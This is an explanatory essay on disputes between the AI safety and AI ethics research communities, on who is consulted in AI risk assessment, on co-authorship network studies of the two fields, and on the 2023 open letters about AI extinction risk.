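# Disputes between AI safety communities and other stakeholders, and who is left out of AI risk assessment

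## The groups in the dispute and what it means to be consulted

AI risk assessment means finding the harms that an artificial intelligence system might cause, ranking them, setting how much harm is acceptable, and checking the system against that limit. Companies assess their models before release, public bodies assess the software they buy, and panels of scientists assess the technology as a whole. Few people object to this in principle. The disputes are about which harms to assess and who should take part, and they have been loud since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They involve more than two sides, one fearing AI and the other welcoming it. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing factions. Many of the people whom AI systems harm today belong to none of these factions.

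### The groups

The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders and advocates who work mainly on preventing severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Many of them worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The community has roots in online forums and in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, has directed more than $530 million to the field since 2016, according to Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*. (Justen works for a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds, and discloses this.) Members of the community disagree about what to do. Some safety groups want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI, while others mainly want the public to understand that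 time may be short, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) report on their efforts to recruit online video makers. They also disagree about Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff founded out of concern for safety. Some call it hypocritical, while others hope that a cautious company at the front of the field can set a standard for the rest.

Researchers and advocates in the AI ethics community work mainly on bias, labour, surveillance and accountability in AI systems already in use. They want companies to answer for current harm, which they tend to trace to social inequalities that the software reproduces or worsens. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that the ethics and safety communities differ at root over how likely it is that people will be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Safety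 researchers generally think this will become possible sooner or later, while ethics researchers consider the chance negligible, if not zero, for the foreseeable future. These estimates affect how urgent each community considers the problem and how much money it would devote to it. The communities also differ in values. Safety work mostly aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics work gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens, so the two might choose different projects even if they agreed on every forecast. Both want firmer regulation and think technology companies seldom take their responsibilities seriously.

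Builders hold that developers should move fast and face few restrictions. They argue that delay leads to lost lives and missed discoveries, and that regulation protects the largest firms. The strongest form of this view is called accelerationism. *Thinking Data & AI Ethics*, from the Edinburgh Futures Institute, places the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen at the extreme. He put "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" on a single list of ideas he considers hostile to technology, making little distinction between the safety and ethics communities.

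Civil society means organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, unions, charities and consumer bodies. They usually want information, enforceable rights and somewhere to complain, and they often speak for affected groups, the people who bear the consequences of an AI system whether or not they use it or have a say in it. Data & Society (2023), an American research institute, gives as examples Black men whom police have wrongly arrested after using facial recognition, women whose faces appear in fake pornography, and people on low incomes whom profiling software keeps out of housing or work. An affected group may have no office, spokesperson or shared programme. Its members may not know they belong to it, since a person who fails to get a flat seldom learns that software ranked the applications.

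These groups overlap. Some safety researchers work at the companies whose products they fear, and a few have written openly about their doubts about working there. A union of data workers, whom companies pay to label, rate or filter material for training and testing AI, would be both civil society and an affected group. According to Justen, the safety community has also taken up job losses, child safety and the concentration of power since 2023, issues that others were already working on.

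"Doomer" is a label for people who think advanced AI may well cause catastrophe. Landau-Taylor (2025), a harsh critic of the people he applies it to, uses the term throughout *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. Yet he grants that their rhetorical opponents coined it, that many of them find it offensive, and that some have adopted it for lack of a better term.

### What counts as safety

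The word "safety" causes more trouble than "doomer" because its definition determines who counts as working on the subject. According to Landau-Taylor, people worried about extinction first called their field "AI safety", then switched to "AI alignment" when others with smaller concerns adopted the original name. Bristow and colleagues record the opposite complaint, that reserving the word for extinction implies that biased police software is not a safety issue for the people it flags.

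In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) develop this complaint into an argument. They write that defining AI safety by existential risk may exclude researchers who approach safety in other ways, lead the public to think that safety work is only about doomsday, and prompt people who doubt the forecasts to resist safety measures. To show what the definition misses, they searched two research databases, followed citations from influential papers, and narrowed nearly 2,800 candidates to 383 papers on making AI safe. They then sorted the papers into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, where systems fail because their data are messy. Papers that discuss existential risk directly fell within the smallest group.

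This is good evidence that plenty of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but weaker evidence of exclusion. The search terms covered words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" was bound to bring in a lot of ordinary engineering. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and, as the paper acknowledges, left out most preprints and the online forums where the people most worried about extinction often argue their case. The study also did not look for anyone who had lost a grant or a committee seat because of the definition.

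The mechanism they describe is still real, because a definition of safety settles in advance whose harm counts. The case for leaving out job losses is that extinction has the highest stakes, and a field that takes on every harm may neglect the one that nobody can undo. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) responds with Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a takeover by a rogue AI, and accumulative ones, in which a slow erosion of economic structures ends in catastrophe. On that view, even a strict definition of safety includes lost livelihoods. But this response depends on the erosion ending in catastrophe, which is at least as hard to show as a takeover. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh do not need to show this, because they accept that existential risk deserves study and object only to making it the test for what counts as AI safety.

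### Where a group can drop out of an assessment

Engineers had procedures for assessing risk long before modern AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) applies one of them, the international standard ISO 31000, to the most capable models. Assessors identify possible harms, rank them by likelihood and severity, compare them with a limit, and reduce any that exceed it. They set the limit beforehand, in a planning stage where they also choose which impacts to emphasise and which outsiders to involve. A group that misses this stage therefore finds most of the important choices already made.

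The standard also calls for "communication and consultation" alongside every stage. Ziosi and colleagues leave that part out to keep their paper manageable, which is reasonable for a single paper. In practice, consultation tends to get left out in the same way, because it can be postponed even when nobody opposes it.

Companies are weak at the planning stage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and many policies use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions, which makes their limits hard for outsiders to dispute.

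*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city judge who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies the written eligibility rules, and a caseworker makes the final decision. The researchers asked municipal staff, staff of the ombudsman (a public mediator between citizens and the city) and two civil society organisations to map how the city governs the tool.

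- **Finding harms: not invited.** The city's public register of algorithms gives a bare "yes" for each of two risk assessments, one on data protection and one on fundamental rights. It does not name who took part, so nobody outside can tell whether the city invited a single claimant.
- **Ranking harms: outside the scope.** The city presents Avola as support for a human decision. But a caseworker who is short of time, or who has to justify any departure from the tool's advice, may simply follow it. An assessment of the software alone will never rank the harm to a claimant who loses benefits that way.
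- **Setting a limit: evidence not accepted.** A limit on errors requires a count of errors. Where the rights assessment called for one, the answer was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Claimants' complaints could supply the number, yet the city may handle them one at a time and never add them up.
- **Checking the system: asked afterwards.** Aldermen approve the tool before the city uses it, relying on results that staff report to them. A claimant's first formal opening is a complaint, after the refusal.

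De Troya and colleagues found no evidence in the city's documents that the tool had violated anyone's rights, and their failure scenarios are hypothetical. Their own study also left out claimants. They chose people who act on claimants' behalf, partly because citizens often need legal and technical help to make a case.

### Arnstein's ladder

An invitation to take part in a decision may give people no power over it. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein proposed a way to tell such invitations from real ones, and people still use it in arguments about AI. She equated participation with power, judged by how far people can determine the result rather than by whether they attend. Her ladder has eight rungs, of which the bottom two are non-participation, the next three are tokenism, and only the top three give citizens power. The AI examples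 in the table are illustrations.

| Rung | What people can do | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and therapy | Lend their names, or submit to being "educated" or "cured" | A company appoints friendly outsiders to a board so that it can advertise their approval |
| Informing | Learn what others have decided | A city publishes a register of its algorithms |
| Consultation | Give an opinion | A company surveys its users, or a ministry takes comments on a draft law |
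| Placation | Advise from a seat at the table | A citizens' panel drafts rules for a model and the company picks the ones it likes |
| Partnership | Negotiate, under terms that neither side can change alone | An employer and a union must both agree before scheduling software changes |
| Delegated power | Decide, through a majority or a veto | Residents hold most seats on the board that can switch off a city's cameras |
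| Citizen control | Run the programme | A community owns a collection of recordings and decides who may train a model on it |

Most real cases are low on the ladder. Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023) sorted recent research on participatory AI by rung in *Power and Public Participation in AI* and found that most of it informs or consults people. They add that many papers are too vague for a reader to tell how much power participants had. Official standards can be just as low. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a comparison of governments, checks whether each has held a public consultation on AI since 2024 and whether it has published a summary of the comments or an account of how it handled them. A government could pass both checks without going above the fourth rung.

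Arnstein's examples, drawn from American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes, show what the upper rungs require. In Philadelphia, residents rejected a plan of more than 400 pages that the city had written without them. They won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own staff, and a veto over what went to the city council. Of the 75 cities in the first round of the federal Model Cities programme, about fifteen came to share significant power with residents, and in all but one of those, angry residents forced the change.

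Consultation is only the fourth rung, but it can still change a plan. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed lessons in shopping because local shopkeepers overcharged them. When consulted, the residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead of the lessons. How much power people have and how much they influence the result are therefore separate questions.

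Arnstein acknowledged the ladder's limits, writing that real programmes might have 150 rungs and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. A government study of Model Cities found that the residents who took part were mostly upwardly mobile workers, whose consent was weak evidence of the views of the unemployed or the very poor. Whenever a civil society organisation speaks for an affected group, it may likewise represent only part of that group.

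### Reasons for and against including affected groups

People who would include affected groups argue first that those groups know things experts do not. Denver is one example. In the Dutch study, the ombudsman's staff raised the possibility that the city's records on a claimant might be out of date, an error that a trusting caseworker could miss. Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* goes further and cites evidence from several fields that public participation prevents harm, sometimes by stopping a project. The institute adds the condition "when done right", and its claim depends heavily on that condition.

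Another argument is about legitimacy. People are more willing to accept a decision if they had a part in it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's worry about resistance to safety measures is based on this argument, and it should concern the safety community even if experts could find every harm without help.

The remaining argument is that people who bear a risk have a moral claim to a say in it, whether or not their involvement improves the result. On the safety community's own premises, this claim extends very widely, because if a system could kill everyone, then everyone is affected. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, describes a workshop where Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, drew a similar conclusion from a technical argument. Safety researchers warn that a system pursuing a stand-in for human goals will sacrifice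 whatever the stand-in omits, and he showed that the same reasoning supports involving more people in AI development.

The usual reasons for limiting participation are technical difficulty, speed and secrecy. The Dutch study provides some support for the first reason, since the ombudsman's staff added least to the maps and one of them called the exercise "a completely different way of thinking". But difficulty matters more at some steps than at others. Few people can test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but technical training gives no one special authority to decide how much of that risk is tolerable.

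Arnstein listed higher cost and lower efficiency among the arguments against community control, and warned readers not to take them lightly. The efficiency argument is stronger for AI because, as Stelling and colleagues note, dangerous capabilities may arrive before the safeguards do and some harms may be irreversible, so a slow process could itself do damage. Participation also takes up participants' time. In the cities Arnstein described, some attended three to five meetings a week without knowing what they were entitled to ask for.

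Secrecy is the hardest of the three to dismiss, because welfare files contain private data and the details of a weapons test could help an attacker. De Troya and colleagues accept that total access is not feasible, and discuss giving fuller information to intermediaries such as watchdogs and oversight bodies. A Dutch municipal ombudsman can already require a city to cooperate with an investigation. Arrangements like that let a few outsiders see the files without opening them to everyone, but someone still has to choose those outsiders.

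## How far AI safety and AI ethics researchers work apart

Companies and governments that want outside advice on AI risk often ask researchers, who tend to suggest people they already know. If safety and ethics researchers have separate professional networks, an assessor who knows people in only one may never hear the concerns of the other. Evidence about the separation comes from interviews, which help explain how the AI safety community formed, and from counts of who writes papers with whom.

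### How the AI safety community formed

A decade ago, AI safety and AI ethics researchers were harder to tell apart. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes a single effort to make AI safe and beneficial. That effort included a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and the Asilomar principles of January 2017, which several thousand AI researchers signed. Among new research groups, the paper lists both the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on safety, and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

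A narrower community was growing at the same time. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues describe it in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024 (dblp). An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that several overlapping circles interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism merged into one community with shared values and methods. Longtermism is the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. The community calls its growth "field-building", a process in which recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other, according to an announcement of a talk by Ahmed (UC Santa Cruz, 2025). The researchers trace this process through web forums and career advice, forecasting,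 research papers and prize competitions.

Ahmed described the recruits in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. Most had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and a few came from physics or philosophy. They read blogs and a short list of books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They also used 80,000 Hours, a careers site linked to effective altruism that judges causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Extinction risk from AI rated highly on neglectedness because few people worked on it, although Ahmed points out that this is no longer true. Student groups, fellowships and boot camps led to jobs at AI companies. This route can be selective without anyone being turned away, because a welfare lawyer or union organiser who knows a great deal about how software affects people would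 probably never come across it.

Donors influenced researchers' questions as well as their careers. Ahmed's team began in 2022 by looking at the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work bearing on its basic assumptions about the future of AI. After FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead warned entrants in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that they would probably never receive the money. Open Philanthropy held its own contest in 2023 and received 135 entries, Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The donor chooses the question and the judges in a contest like this, but both contests also offered people money to change the donor's mind, which closed communities don't usually do.

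The AI safety community publishes much of its research on forums without peer review, and Ahmed says a sense of urgency leads people to build on one another's posts very quickly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers escaped academia's drawbacks this way but may also have lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is outside checking. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations in some depth. With only ten papers in the sample, the true share that cite such checks could be as high as 28%, and the pilot did not include mainstream AI papers for comparison. Navaie proposes a code of research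 practice that would let reviewers, funders and affected communities inspect and contest safety claims.

People inside the community doubt that it is as unified as this account suggests. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 safety experts and found more opposition than expected to the standard fear of an AI takeover. Ahmed noticed something similar when people wearing effective altruist merchandise told her that they did not really identify as effective altruists and just enjoyed the company. *Whose Safety?* (2026) is much harsher, calling the community insular and, following the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, tracing its ideas to eugenics. The origin of these ideas is poor evidence of what researchers believe now, and Ahmed found most of her interviewees earnest. Her team chose not to study the AI ethics community in depth, so their work cannot show whether ethics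 researchers have reading lists, favoured funders and closed circles of their own.

### Counting who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for the divide in published papers. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or trustworthy AI.
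2. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, which left 11,831.
3. A language model read each title and abstract and removed papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.
4. They gave each paper a score, the number of safety keywords it matched divided by all the keywords it matched. A score of 1 makes a paper "pure" safety, 0 makes it pure ethics, and anything between makes it "mixed". Authors got scores in the same way from all their papers.
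5. They linked authors who had written together, leaving out everyone with only one paper. The resulting network has 4,564 authors.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the ties in this network are within a camp. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone. They published a revised version of the paper with the same numbers in conference proceedings in July 2026.

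They also report that 51% of the 4,564 authors are mixed. This is hard to square with their statement that four in five collaborations join people "exclusively focused" on one side. Some arithmetic helps. For every tie that crosses between the camps, a rate of 73.5% implies about 2.77 ties within safety, and a rate of 68.2% implies about 2.14 within ethics. The overall share within a camp is then

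(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%,

which is exactly the published figure. There is no room in this sum for ties to a third, mixed kind of author. Either the calculation omits the mixed authors or it puts each of them in one of the two camps.

Without the mixed authors, every co-authorship tie would be within a camp, and the figure would be 100%, not 83.1%. This is because a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so the two cannot have written a paper together. The most likely explanation is that Roytburg and Miller assigned mixed authors to whichever side they leaned towards, a step they do not describe. If so, both percentages can be right. Half the authors have some work on each side, and five in six ties join people who lean the same way.

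That is still a lot of clustering, since two equally sized camps that mixed at random would have about 50% of their ties within a camp. But the method produces some of this clustering. A safety paper written by two people moves both of their scores towards safety, and if one of them has only two papers, that paper is half the evidence for their label. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but this also breaks the link between authors' labels and their papers, so the test cannot detect the problem. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together.

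The 51% figure has the opposite weakness, because a paper needs very little to count as mixed. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "honesty", and the ethics list includes "transparency" and "misinformation". A paper on stopping chatbots from spreading misinformation could count as mixed because of its wording. When Roytburg and Miller tried the keywords on 225 papers they had sorted by hand, the false-positive rate was 41.3% for the safety words and 56% for the ethics words. The language model later removed most of the irrelevant papers and assigned each remaining paper to a field, but the scores came from the keywords.

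The 83.1% figure excludes authors with only one paper. Only about 9% of these authors are mixed, because they had just one chance to be, and they almost always match their co-authors. Including them would probably have raised the figure, so excluding them probably weakened the support for the paper's conclusion. It also removed 78% of the people in the data, many of them newcomers, who might be the easiest to persuade to work across the two fields.

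Labelling papers as AI safety or AI ethics depends on a disputed boundary. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a definition that counts all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as AI safety. Under that definition, most papers on both sides would belong to a single field.

### Whether a few people hold the two fields together

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the links between the fields are fragile. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and counted how many ran through the best-connected people. They write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging links, but the underlying figure, 88.1%, is for the top 5% of authors.

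To test whether this is unusual, the study compared the real network with two artificial ones. One had shuffled labels, and the other kept each author's number of ties but randomised their partners. The study then removed the best-connected authors from each artificial network.

| Authors removed | Ties within a camp | Links through top 5% of authors | Same, labels shuffled | Same, partners randomised |
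|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 5% of authors account for almost as large a share of the links between two random groups as of those between safety and ethics. Prolific authors connect researchers across any grouping, and would do so even if safety and ethics were not divided. Roytburg and Miller write that removing top authors cuts the links much faster in the real network than in the artificial ones, but in their own data the links fall at about the same rate as in the shuffled network and more slowly than in the randomised one.

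The second column is better evidence for their view. The share of ties within a camp rises as prolific authors are removed, reaching 90.7% after 400 removals, so these authors do connect the camps more than others do. But when Roytburg and Miller linked papers by shared authors instead of authors by shared papers, only 46.5% of the links from safety papers led to another safety paper, so safety research hardly looks closed on that measure.

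The distances between researchers are also mixed evidence of a divide. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are shuffled. But the figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. Within seven links, the gap between the fields is no longer statistically significant.

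### The safety research that conferences miss

Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they have not been peer reviewed and many reappear as conference papers. Excluding them affects the two sides unequally. The two main ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, supply 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. The nearest equivalent for safety in the sample, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, supplies 112. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) noted that AI safety had no independent conference and that its researchers met in workshops at larger ones.

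The safety papers in the sample therefore come mostly from general machine learning conferences, and many of their authors may have no connection with the community Ahmed describes. The sample leaves out people who write mainly on forums. The data don't show whether these people work only with one another, which would make the true divide wider than the study found, or also work with ethics researchers on reports or policy, outside conferences, which would make it narrower.

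Some social science doctoral students studied AI safety research by choosing 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 that people in the field treat as essential, using forums, social media and expert reading lists. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and over 95% of the authors are connected in one network. Fewer than a tenth have had more than one affiliation, but they make up over 60% of the most important go-betweens. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the three institutions that produced the most papers, but they are less central to the network than the leading universities.

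Safety researchers who saw a draft objected that 200 papers were too few. One noted that a single fellowship, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, and that universities might look central only because fellowships recruit mentors from them. The students accepted that both points needed checking. Their network shows universities and companies working together on safety, but without a set of ethics papers for comparison, it doesn't show how open either is to ethics researchers.

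### What the two fields write about

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analyses the content of 3,555 papers. The ethics papers are everything published at FAccT and AIES from 2018 to July 2025. The safety papers come from an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers and from the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. This approach avoids sorting papers by keyword and includes some safety research not published at conferences, but it leaves out forum posts.

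A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly it deals with the other field's positions) and integration (how far it combines the concerns of both fields). Counting 3 and 4 as high and 1 and 2 as low on each measure gives four ways of handling the divide.

| Way of handling the divide | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
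|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement: leaves the other field aside | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence: puts both sets of concerns side by side without debating them | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging: faces the disagreements and works on a shared problem | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation: rejects the other field's framing | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

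Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, often because their authors argue that focusing on existential risk distracts from present harm. Safety papers mention the other field more often, but usually in passing.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the 95.4% of all papers they place in this category include every paper that had no reason to discuss them. A study of biased loan software, for example, would count as disengagement even if it left out rogue AI only because the topic was irrelevant. The counts for the three rare categories are also less certain than they look, because human and model scores agreed only moderately at first, and agreement improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

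Some topics belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers study facial recognition, software that monitors workers, data collection without consent, and automated decisions that people cannot appeal, while safety researchers study catastrophic risk, collusion between AI agents, systems that improve themselves, and outsiders who tamper with the reward signals that agents learn from. Both fields work on explaining how models reach their outputs, flawed benchmarks, weak governance, and malicious use. Both also study how to learn what people value and build it into AI systems, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider perhaps the most striking overlap.

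Papers that engage with the other field mostly do so over values, and hardly ever over engineering. About three in ten bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with one in ten disengaged papers. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness against attack, a subject of one in five disengaged papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more bridging, but they accept that forcing the fields together could dilute both and that some disagreements about values should remain. Roytburg and Miller favor integration more strongly and recommend joint conference tracks and shared benchmarks. They attribute the separation partly to the argument about distraction and partly to engineers' complaint that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model. They cannot test this explanation with their network, because different university departments and funders could produce the same pattern.

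### People who do not write papers

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the divide carries over into policy, where documents on catastrophic risk neglect bias and those on ethics neglect catastrophe. Co-authorship data cannot show this either. To learn whether the separation changed an assessment, someone would have to trace who raised a particular harm, who heard about it and how they responded.

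Co-authorship data contain even less information about affected groups, whose members rarely write research papers. A welfare claimant or data worker who takes part in a study usually appears in it as a statistic or an anonymous quotation. A co-authorship network would therefore look the same whether the researchers had spent two years with tenants or never met one. If every safety researcher wrote a paper with an ethics researcher, the divide in these networks would almost disappear, even if no claimant or data worker had taken part in the research.

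The distance between the fields may still matter to affected people. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the ethics papers included methods for involving people in the design of AI systems, while the safety papers included almost none. Ethics research is therefore one of the few ways affected people's views reach the literature, and a risk assessor who reads only safety papers will miss most of those views. Corbett and colleagues found that most participatory AI research only informs or consults people, so even there their influence is limited. Some of the researchers closest to affected groups may not appear in either literature. In the Overthink interview, Ahmed said that many people who work on labour and other social questions about AI, including her, do not describe their work as AI ethics.

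## The 2023 open letters on AI extinction risk and the ethics researchers' reply

The two fields, already distant, began to quarrel publicly in the spring of 2023, within weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-4. Safety advocates published a long letter in March and a single-sentence appeal in May. Ethics researchers objected that such appeals drew attention away from people AI was already harming.

### The three texts

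*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not act quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. The institute is a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. According to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), its staff wrote the text after consulting the heads of several AI organisations and experts such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

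The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Most of the others on the institute's list of prominent signatories were professors or heads of organisations, and none was listed as a trade union representative.

The first footnote of the letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, as evidence that AI poses profound risks. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these.

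The second appeal, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came on 30 May. It is 22 words long and describes reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. None of those three executives is on the list of prominent names under the pause letter, which would have interrupted their companies' work, while the statement required nothing of them. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

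| Text | Harms named | People named as at risk | Measures proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that replace people, loss of control of civilisation | Society and humanity as a whole | A six-month pause, new regulators, audits, watermarks, liability, public money for safety research |
| Ethics researchers' reply, March 2023 | Exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, power in few hands | Immigrants facing "digital border walls", women forced to wear specific clothing, workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs, artists, gig workers | Disclosure of training data and model designs, and companies that answer for their products' outputs |
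| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | Extinction | Nobody in particular | None |

Gebru and her co-authors wrote that the pause letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. That was too strong, because the letter included concerns about propaganda and job losses and a call for liability when AI causes harm. But it included nothing about the people who filter a model's outputs or whose work companies use as training data. The institute replied the same day, saying that it found discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers "deeply concerning" and had supported laws against them. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four authors, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the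 institute.

Both sides wrote that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions. Gebru and her colleagues added that academics should not make them either, since many depend on Silicon Valley for money, and that the five groups they listed "should have a say". Judging by the bylines, none of those groups helped write any of the three texts. Gebru and her colleagues worked at a research institute, a university and an AI company.

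Signatures also don't reliably show which camp a person belongs to. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who objects to making existential risk the test for what counts as AI safety, signed the extinction statement.

### The distraction argument

The complaint soon spread beyond the four authors. In June 2023 the editors of Nature told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* (2024) later set out to answer. Critics rarely write the argument out in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

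1. Public attention, money and lawmakers' time for dealing with AI are limited.
2. Talk of extinction draws some of them away from present harms.
3. Present harms fall mostly on people with little power, who cannot easily win the attention back.
4. The risk of extinction is too small or too speculative to justify that loss.
5. Therefore, influential people should stop promoting extinction as a priority.

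The fourth premise often goes unstated, and most of the disagreement depends on it. If Meredith Whittaker, a leading critic, is right that extinction risk is a "ghost story", then diverting even a little money to it is a waste. If the risk is substantial, moving some money towards it may be correct even though somebody loses. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Häggström, a mathematician who signed the pause letter, calls this a core issue and argues that the risk is real. He reasons that people can probably build machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain power, perhaps soon, and that nobody has a convincing plan for giving such machines goals that suit us. He complains that ethics researchers seldom say where this reasoning fails. But Bristow and colleagues collect objections from ethics researchers, who say that safety researchers put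 probabilities on catastrophe without evidence, draw faulty analogies with nuclear weapons, and do not explain how an AI system would kill everyone.

The second premise is a causal claim. Häggström points out that it holds if safety and ethics draw on a fixed pool of resources, but that publicity about one may enlarge the pool for both. Suppose ethics work receives $60 million of a $100 million pool. If alarm about extinction raises the pool to $150 million and cuts the ethics share to 45%, ethics work gains $7.5 million. If the pool grows only to $120 million with the same cut in share, ethics work loses $6 million. Ethics work loses money whenever its share shrinks by a larger factor than the pool grows, and reasoning about the two fields cannot determine whether that will happen.

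Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that these calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. This may be because ethics researchers felt short of money and attention, and so had more reason to complain about distraction. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers suffered professionally for raising concerns about AI, often at companies that now invest heavily in the safety community's concerns, or at least claim to take them seriously.

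In reply to the third premise, the safety side argues that extinction would kill the powerless along with everyone else, so a gig worker has as much to lose as a billionaire. Häggström suggests, in what he calls speculation, that people used to seeing society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups find such an equal risk hard to take in. Critics use the equal risk to explain why elites worry about extinction. Bristow and colleagues quote one who says that elites are unlikely to suffer from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". Neither Häggström's speculation nor the critic's remark is evidence about how likely extinction is.

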